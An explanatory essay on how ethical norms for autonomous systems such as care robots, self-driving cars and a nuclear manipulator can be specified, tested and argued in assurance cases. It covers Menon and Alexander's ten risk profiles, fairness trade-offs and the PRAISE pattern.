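Some norms are hard to write as rules because they depend on what other people will do. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A self-driving car could assume that other drivers will keep to a steady speed and calculate whether the gap is large enough, but if an approaching driver speeds up, the car may force that driver to brake. If it instead assumed that every driver might speed up as much as possible, it could wait a very long time at a busy junction.

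Another problem is that, in the rule language Feng and colleagues use, the robot tests an exception only at the moment of the trigger. If a user who has fallen refuses help but changes her mind 20 seconds later, the rule, applied literally, would still prevent a call until the ban ended. The team could add a rule requiring a call whenever she asks for one, but that would conflict with the ban unless they changed the ban too. Calinescu and colleagues also note that consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions many times a second. Somebody has to decide how often the robot should ask again, since asking too often would be maddening and asking too rarely could mean it acts on consent she no longer gives.

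No team can foresee every situation. A search for gaps finds only the harms that someone has thought to describe, and a formal model cannot include a feature that nobody knew about. Leahy and colleagues recommend developing ways for a system to detect that its surroundings no longer match its model. The system would still need a fallback, which may also be wrong for an unexpected situation. For example, a care robot that doesn't recognise what is happening could call a person, unless the telephone line has failed.

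### Learned behaviour

Many modern systems contain no written rules for a checker to examine. A neural network trained to drive uses millions of numerical settings to convert camera images into steering and braking, and none of them is labelled as a rule such as "give cyclists room". Abeywickrama and colleagues consider it an open problem how to specify the behaviour of such "black box" models.

Developers can include the norm in the training examples. Calinescu and colleagues would train the care robot on falls where the user accepts help and falls where she refuses it, with each response marked right or wrong. The network may still learn something other than the norm. If most of the refusals in the examples happened in daylight, it might become less willing to call for help during the day. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a real case in which software appeared to detect COVID-19 in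 X-ray images accurately but relied on irrelevant features.

Another approach is to test the trained system against the written rules. Testers can stage or simulate thousands of situations and count the violations. If a car breaks a rule once in every 1,000 situations, there is about a 74 per cent chance that 300 random tests will reveal no violations. Testers would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They can find violations with fewer tests by concentrating on situations where one seems likely, but they then learn less about how often violations will happen in ordinary use.

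Engineers can sometimes prove directly that a small network has a certain property. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network designed to stop aircraft from colliding would never report that all was clear when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching. This was possible partly because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance, angle and speed. Nobody can define "undressed" or "frightened" as a range of pixel values, so engineers can't yet prove that a network that processes camera images will comply with a norm about either.

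Developers can also add a supervisor that checks a learned system's possible actions against rules. Emery Neufeld and colleagues did this in 2021 with a program that had learned to play the video game *Pac-Man*, adding a rule against eating the ghosts. The supervisor identified the moves that complied and let the program choose among them. When no move complied, it allowed the least bad one, so someone still had to specify what made one move worse than another.

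This arrangement is probably the most practical for a care robot, because developers can inspect and verify the supervising rules even if they cannot do the same for the network. But the supervisor often relies on another learned system to detect what is happening. If that system mistakes a groan for "no", the supervisor will block a call for help that the user needs. If the supervisor has never intervened, the robot may have learned the norm well, or it may be failing to notice when people fall. Testers would have to stage some falls to find out which.

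## From an ethical position to design requirements and an assurance case

A rule that engineers can check still needs a reason. If a car brakes for anything that might be a person, it will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and a motorcyclist who runs into the back of it may want to know why its developers accepted that. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Menon and Alexander set out a method for turning an ethical position into a design and recording each step so that outsiders can follow it. They wrote it for cars that do all of the driving, but their earlier version, published in 2018, was for any autonomous system. They leave the choice of ethical position largely to the developer, as long as it complies with human rights law.

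### Why several designs can all be ALARP

Menon and Alexander point out that several designs for the same car may each make the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) while exposing different people to the remaining risk. One reason is that a precaution against one danger can increase another. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but also makes the car brake for "phantom" objects, which can cause a collision.

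Cost can have a similar effect. A precaution may be too expensive to justify against any single hazard but reasonable if the developer spreads its cost over several. Two careful teams could therefore install different precautions because they grouped the hazards differently.

Menon and Alexander add that developers may have missed some hazards or counted overlapping ones twice. Both are likely with a new technology, but they are errors in the analysis. A design with an overlooked hazard may only appear to be ALARP, so a regulator should ask for a better analysis before anyone discusses how to share the risk.

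When all the designs pass, whoever picks one also decides who bears the remaining risk. Companies often pick the design that is cheapest or easiest to build, and they have long recorded those reasons. According to Menon and Alexander, they have had no comparable way to record an ethical reason for treating one risk as more important than another. A manager who picks the cheapest design may never notice that it puts cyclists in more danger than another would.

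### The ten risk profiles

Safety engineers usually calculate a risk by multiplying the harm by its likelihood. Menon and Alexander would also record who is exposed, where and when the harm occurs, and what causes it. The developer then chooses a risk profile, which is a declared rule for which risks to reduce first. Menon and Alexander describe ten such profiles.

| What the developer considers | Profile | What the developer reduces first |
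|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and harm | Likelihood | The most likely risks |
| | Severity | Catastrophic risks, even if they are unlikely |
| Who is exposed | Exposure | Risks to a chosen group, such as children |
| Where the harm occurs | Local | Harm close to the vehicle |
| | Global | Harm further away, such as to a patient whose ambulance is stuck in a traffic jam |
| When the harm occurs | Time-critical | Immediate harm |
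| | Long-term benefit | Total risk over the long term, even if risk rises at first |
| Cause | Risk causes | Risks from a chosen source, such as hacking |
| Balance between risks | Fairness in improvement | Every risk, by an equal amount |
| | Fairness in outcome | The highest risks, until all are at a similar level |

A profile can determine how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose that, over the same distance, a less sensitive detector leads to 10 minor collisions and two fatal ones, while a more sensitive one leads to 30 minor collisions and one fatal one. The likelihood profile favours the less sensitive detector because minor collisions are the most common risk, but the severity profile favours the more sensitive one because it leads to fewer deaths. Most people would probably accept 20 extra minor collisions to prevent a death, but they might hesitate at 2,000, especially if some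 caused lasting neck injuries.

The exposure profile can turn "avoid harming children" into a requirement for components that better detect children and distinguish them from adults. Few people would object to better detection. But Menon and Alexander also suggest using this profile to make a car avoid children rather than adults when it cannot avoid both, which would conflict with Germany's ban on weighing people's ages. Naming the profile therefore does not specify which of these designs the developer intends.

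Some of the profiles also need clearer definitions. The time-critical profile gives priority to avoiding immediate harm, but in its example, developers choose a fuel that irritates people's lungs now over one that harms the environment later. Menon and Alexander define the severity profile by events that kill many people, but apply it to any fatal accident.

Menon and Alexander are most cautious about the long-term benefit profile. A developer might use it to justify releasing cars before there is enough evidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers, in the hope of saving more lives later. Menon and Alexander say this is not current good practice and needs appropriate justification. In 2018 they would have allowed the profile only as an adjustment to another one, because the developer might be unable to show that the risk was ALARP in the short term.

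The list is not meant to be complete, and developers can combine profiles. For example, a company worried about both terrorism and crashes that injure several people might combine the severity and risk-cause profiles. It could then limit the car to low speeds and install security updates as soon as they appear. Menon and Alexander left how to select the right combination to future work.

### Three ways to halve the harm

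The two fairness profiles sound similar but can lead to very different results. Suppose human drivers in a town harm 120 people a year: 48 pedestrians, 24 cyclists and 48 vehicle occupants. A company has three designs for a self-driving car, each of which would halve that total.

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 48 | 24 | 48 | 120 |
| Equal reductions | 28 | 4 | 28 | 60 |
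| Equal final levels | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Proportional halving | 24 | 12 | 24 | 60 |

"Fairness in outcome" clearly means equal final levels, but "fairness in improvement" could mean either equal reductions or proportional halving. In 2018, Menon and Alexander defined it as a similar absolute reduction in every risk, which gives equal reductions. But they also wrote that the risks would keep much the same proportions as under a human, and only proportional halving does that. With equal reductions, pedestrians go from twice as many injuries as cyclists to seven times as many. The 2019 wording, "an equal decrease", suggests equal reductions but could also mean an equal percentage. If a developer specifies only "fairness in improvement", the engineers can't tell whether to aim for four injured cyclists a year or 12.

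Two of the designs also transfer risk in Menon and Alexander's sense, because they raise at least one group's share of the harm. Equal reductions raise the pedestrians' share from 40 to 47 per cent, and equal final levels raise the cyclists' share from 20 to 33 per cent. Proportional halving leaves every share unchanged, which makes it easier to defend but not necessarily fairer, because it preserves any unfairness in how human drivers already treat cyclists.

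The totals are also a poor measure of the risk to each person. If people in the town travel 40 times as far by car as by bicycle, equal final levels would leave cyclists with 40 times the risk per mile. The developer has to specify whether a "similar level" refers to the number of people harmed, the risk per person or the risk per mile. Equal reductions may be impossible, since no design could prevent 20 injuries to cyclists in a town where only 15 occur.

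### The ethics assurance case, claim by claim

The ethics assurance case records which position the developer chose and how the design follows from it. Its top claim is that the car's behaviour is and will remain ethically appropriate. Menon and Alexander support this with five other claims, labelled A1 to E1, which they adapted from four principles in a British defence safety standard. If the company with three designs chose proportional halving, it could use the five claims as follows.

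For claim A1, the company has to show that its engineers followed a suitable professional code throughout development. It could use audit records, training records and documented procedures.

Claim B1 is that the company has adequately specified the ethics it wants the car to embody, and that these ethics comply with the law and with social and ethical norms where the car will drive. The company would state that harm to each group should fall by half and explain why it rejected the other two allocations. It could cite laws, policies, earlier designs, the results of public consultation and any objections already raised. The car should act in ways that other drivers might plausibly expect, though it does not have to drive exactly as a person would.

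Claim C1 covers the step from the ethical position to the design. The company specifies a risk profile for every relevant situation, environment and stage of the car's life, and shows that the design requirements follow from it. "Halve the harm to cyclists" might become a minimum distance at which the car must detect an unlit bicycle in rain. The evidence comes from the design specification and the safety case.

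For claim D1, the company shows that the car meets these requirements. It first describes compliant behaviour, then provides test results and traces each one back to the ethical position. If it has written some norms as rules, it can also report how often the car broke them in simulation. Before launch, the company can test detection distances but not whether injuries will halve.

Claim E1 covers behaviour that emerges later because the surroundings change or the software learns. The company compares the car's likely behaviour with the specified ethics and deals with any conflicts as far as is reasonably practicable. If electric scooters became common and the car often failed to detect them, the company would have to respond even though nobody had mentioned scooters in the original requirements.

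Menon and Alexander apply the same qualification, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to the top claim. They argue that no car can be completely ethical, just as none can be completely safe, and that the judgement will always be partly subjective. They did not develop an ethical equivalent of the defence standard's further principle about confidence. A regulator therefore has a list of claims to look for but little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

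### The same claims for a nuclear manipulator

The claims can also be used outside road transport, with different evidence. For example, an autonomous arm that repacks old waste containers in a shielded room might stop whenever a sensor detects that a container may be slipping. A technician sometimes has to go in to restart it, and receives a dose of radiation. Making the sensor less sensitive would reduce the number of stops, and so the number of technicians exposed, but the arm would be more likely to drop a container and cause a leak that reaches the site's neighbours.

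The likelihood profile favours the less sensitive setting because small doses to technicians are the more common harm. The severity profile favours the more sensitive setting, which protects the neighbours at the technicians' expense. An outline of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for the manipulator | What changes from the car |
|---|---|---|
| A1: professional conduct | Audit and training records, including training for nuclear work | Very little |
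| B1: the specified ethics and local norms | Dose limits, nuclear safety law, and consultation with technicians and neighbours | Nearly everything, because the law, the people at risk and their expectations are different |
| C1: from position to design | A risk profile for each task, with requirements for the slip sensor, the grip and any second barrier | The steps are the same, but the profile and requirements may differ |
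| D1: the specified behaviour | Trials with dummy containers, including deliberate slips | The tests |
| E1: later conflicts | Checks for radiation damage to sensors and for containers that do not match their records | The kinds of change to look for |

A profile that suits a car may be hard to justify in a nuclear plant. For the car, fairness in outcome usually means protecting pedestrians and cyclists first. Applied to the manipulator, it would probably mean protecting the technicians first, since each normally faces a higher dose than any neighbour of the plant. But the legal dose limit is much stricter for the public than for workers, so the operator would have to explain under claim B1 why it gave priority to trained employees.

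### A pattern based on four principles

Porter and colleagues put more of the ethical argument into the template. Their PRAISE pattern uses the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, nonmaleficence, respect for human autonomy and justice. Transparency supports these principles. Under their definition, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Somebody will object to almost any system, so the test is whether the objection is reasonable.

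The pattern begins with three tables listing who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, and whose autonomy the system limits. For a robotaxi service, the first table might list cheaper journeys for passengers, the second the risk of injury and loss of privacy for pedestrians, and the third a lone passenger at night who could not refuse to share the car with a drunken group. The tables also include human taxi drivers, who may lose their jobs.

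Under justice, the developer and the people affected consider the three tables together. They first look for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk without benefit, or one that gets very little benefit and no compensation. If they cannot remove these by changing the system's design or how people use it, Porter and colleagues think the system should not go into use. They then check whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, for example by offering convenient travel that wheelchair users cannot use.

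Finally, specialists and representatives of the people affected discuss what remains. They use reflective equilibrium, adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together. They might accept the robotaxis on condition that the council publishes air quality figures and the taxi drivers get retraining. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the richest participants from dominating.

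Menon and Alexander's case could support any of the town's three designs if the company justified its choice and showed that the design followed from it. Using their pattern, Porter and colleagues would also ask whether any group could reasonably reject the result. A cyclist might object to equal final levels because another design would harm only four cyclists instead of 20. A pedestrian could reply that the other design would harm eight more pedestrians and eight more occupants. The pattern has no formula for deciding between these two arguments, and the discussion might not end in agreement.

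Porter and colleagues defend their use of principles against Luke Munn, who argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They reply that they define the disputed terms, allow for trade-offs and can include detailed engineering work, such as checking training data. They also expect regulators to make ethical requirements harder to ignore. The replies about definitions and trade-offs are convincing, but a company can still ignore the pattern wherever no regulator requires it.

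They acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or limits on people's autonomy. They also leave open whom to list as affected. The list could include miners who supply the metals for a car's computer, workers who label its training images, and future generations. A longer list would make the assurance case harder to manage, but a short one could leave out serious harms.

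### Applications and later versions

Porter and colleagues illustrated their pattern with an imaginary robotaxi. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues applied it to Dora, a real telemedicine system that holds clinical conversations with patients, and published interim findings. The University of York describes this as an evaluation carried out with Ufonia, the company behind Dora. Applying the pattern to a real system is useful progress, but several of the researchers work for Ufonia. Dora is also an incomplete test of the pattern for cars and weapons, which can injure people who never chose to use them.

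The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, is an open-source tool for building and sharing assurance cases. *E-LENS* (2025) links an ethics assurance case to users' requirements and proposes using that case as a basis for certifying AI systems. A case that starts from users' requirements would need particular care not to overlook bystanders.

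The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has published a safety argument for AI that covers both the technology and its social setting, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, also from York, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". They leave the legal and ethical questions to separate guidance and cite Porter and colleagues' work as an example. A developer who uses only SACE will still need to decide who should bear the remaining risk.

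### Objections and the authors' replies

A company can use Menon and Alexander's template to defend a selfish position. In one of their examples, a developer gives priority to children because it fears bad publicity if its car is the first to injure a child. Menon and Alexander say they deliberately allowed for selfish motives so that the case would show the real reasons for a design as well as the attractive ones. They expect such a developer to have a comparatively weak justification under claim B1, but add that the behaviour may be acceptable even if the motive is not.

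The point about behaviour is sound, because a child who avoids injury benefits whatever the company's motive. But a company that fears bad publicity can write that it cares about children, and a reviewer would struggle to prove otherwise. Reviewers would do better to examine who gains and who loses from the design, which they can check. They also need the power to reject a design, because the template does not stop a company from openly favouring its own customers.

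Publishing a position does not mean that people consent to it either. Menon and Alexander are right that people need to know about risk trade-offs before they can consent to them, but a pedestrian may read the whole assurance case, disagree with it and still have to cross roads that the vehicles use.

Other versions of the ethics assurance case have the same problem. *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems* (Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar, 2017) presents a case designed to show that users know about ethically sensitive decisions and can judge them for themselves. In its example, a car may control its own speed even when the driver is rushing a patient to hospital. The manufacturer explains this in the manual, through the seller and with a sticker on the dashboard. The driver can then choose a different car, but this information does not help a cyclist outside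 the car.

Porter and colleagues suggest that trusted and trustworthy regulators could consent on behalf of people who cannot practically consent themselves. A regulator can represent those people's interests, but its approval is not their consent. Porter and colleagues also warn that too much information can distract people from a developer's bad intentions. Publication is still worthwhile because it gives people something specific to challenge, and it is most useful if they can challenge it before the system goes into service.

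Another weakness is the lack of practical testing. In 2019, Menon and Alexander planned a case study and hoped to develop more profiles with industry. Their paper shows how a developer could organise an argument, but gives no evidence that the method leads to better designs. The work on Dora partly addresses this gap for Porter and colleagues' pattern, but doesn't test the ten risk profiles.

A well-organised argument can also be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. An ethics case could fail in the same way if those preparing it looked only for evidence to support a decision they had already made.

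Suppose the company with three designs chose equal final levels but relied on police records that missed half of all injuries to cyclists. In its assurance case, the company would claim 20 injuries in each group, when its cars had injured 40 cyclists. The central claim of fairness would be false even if every claim in the case cited a document.

The main reply in these papers is that a structured argument is easier to question. Menon and Alexander want regulators to be able to examine each decision, and Porter and colleagues insist that nobody should treat their pattern as a checklist. For safety cases, Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate argument for trusting each important piece of information, such as the list of hazards. In the town example, the company would have to explain how it counted injured cyclists, and a reviewer could compare the police figures with hospital records.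 Better figures would correct the claim about equality, but the company would still have to justify choosing equal final levels over the other two designs.
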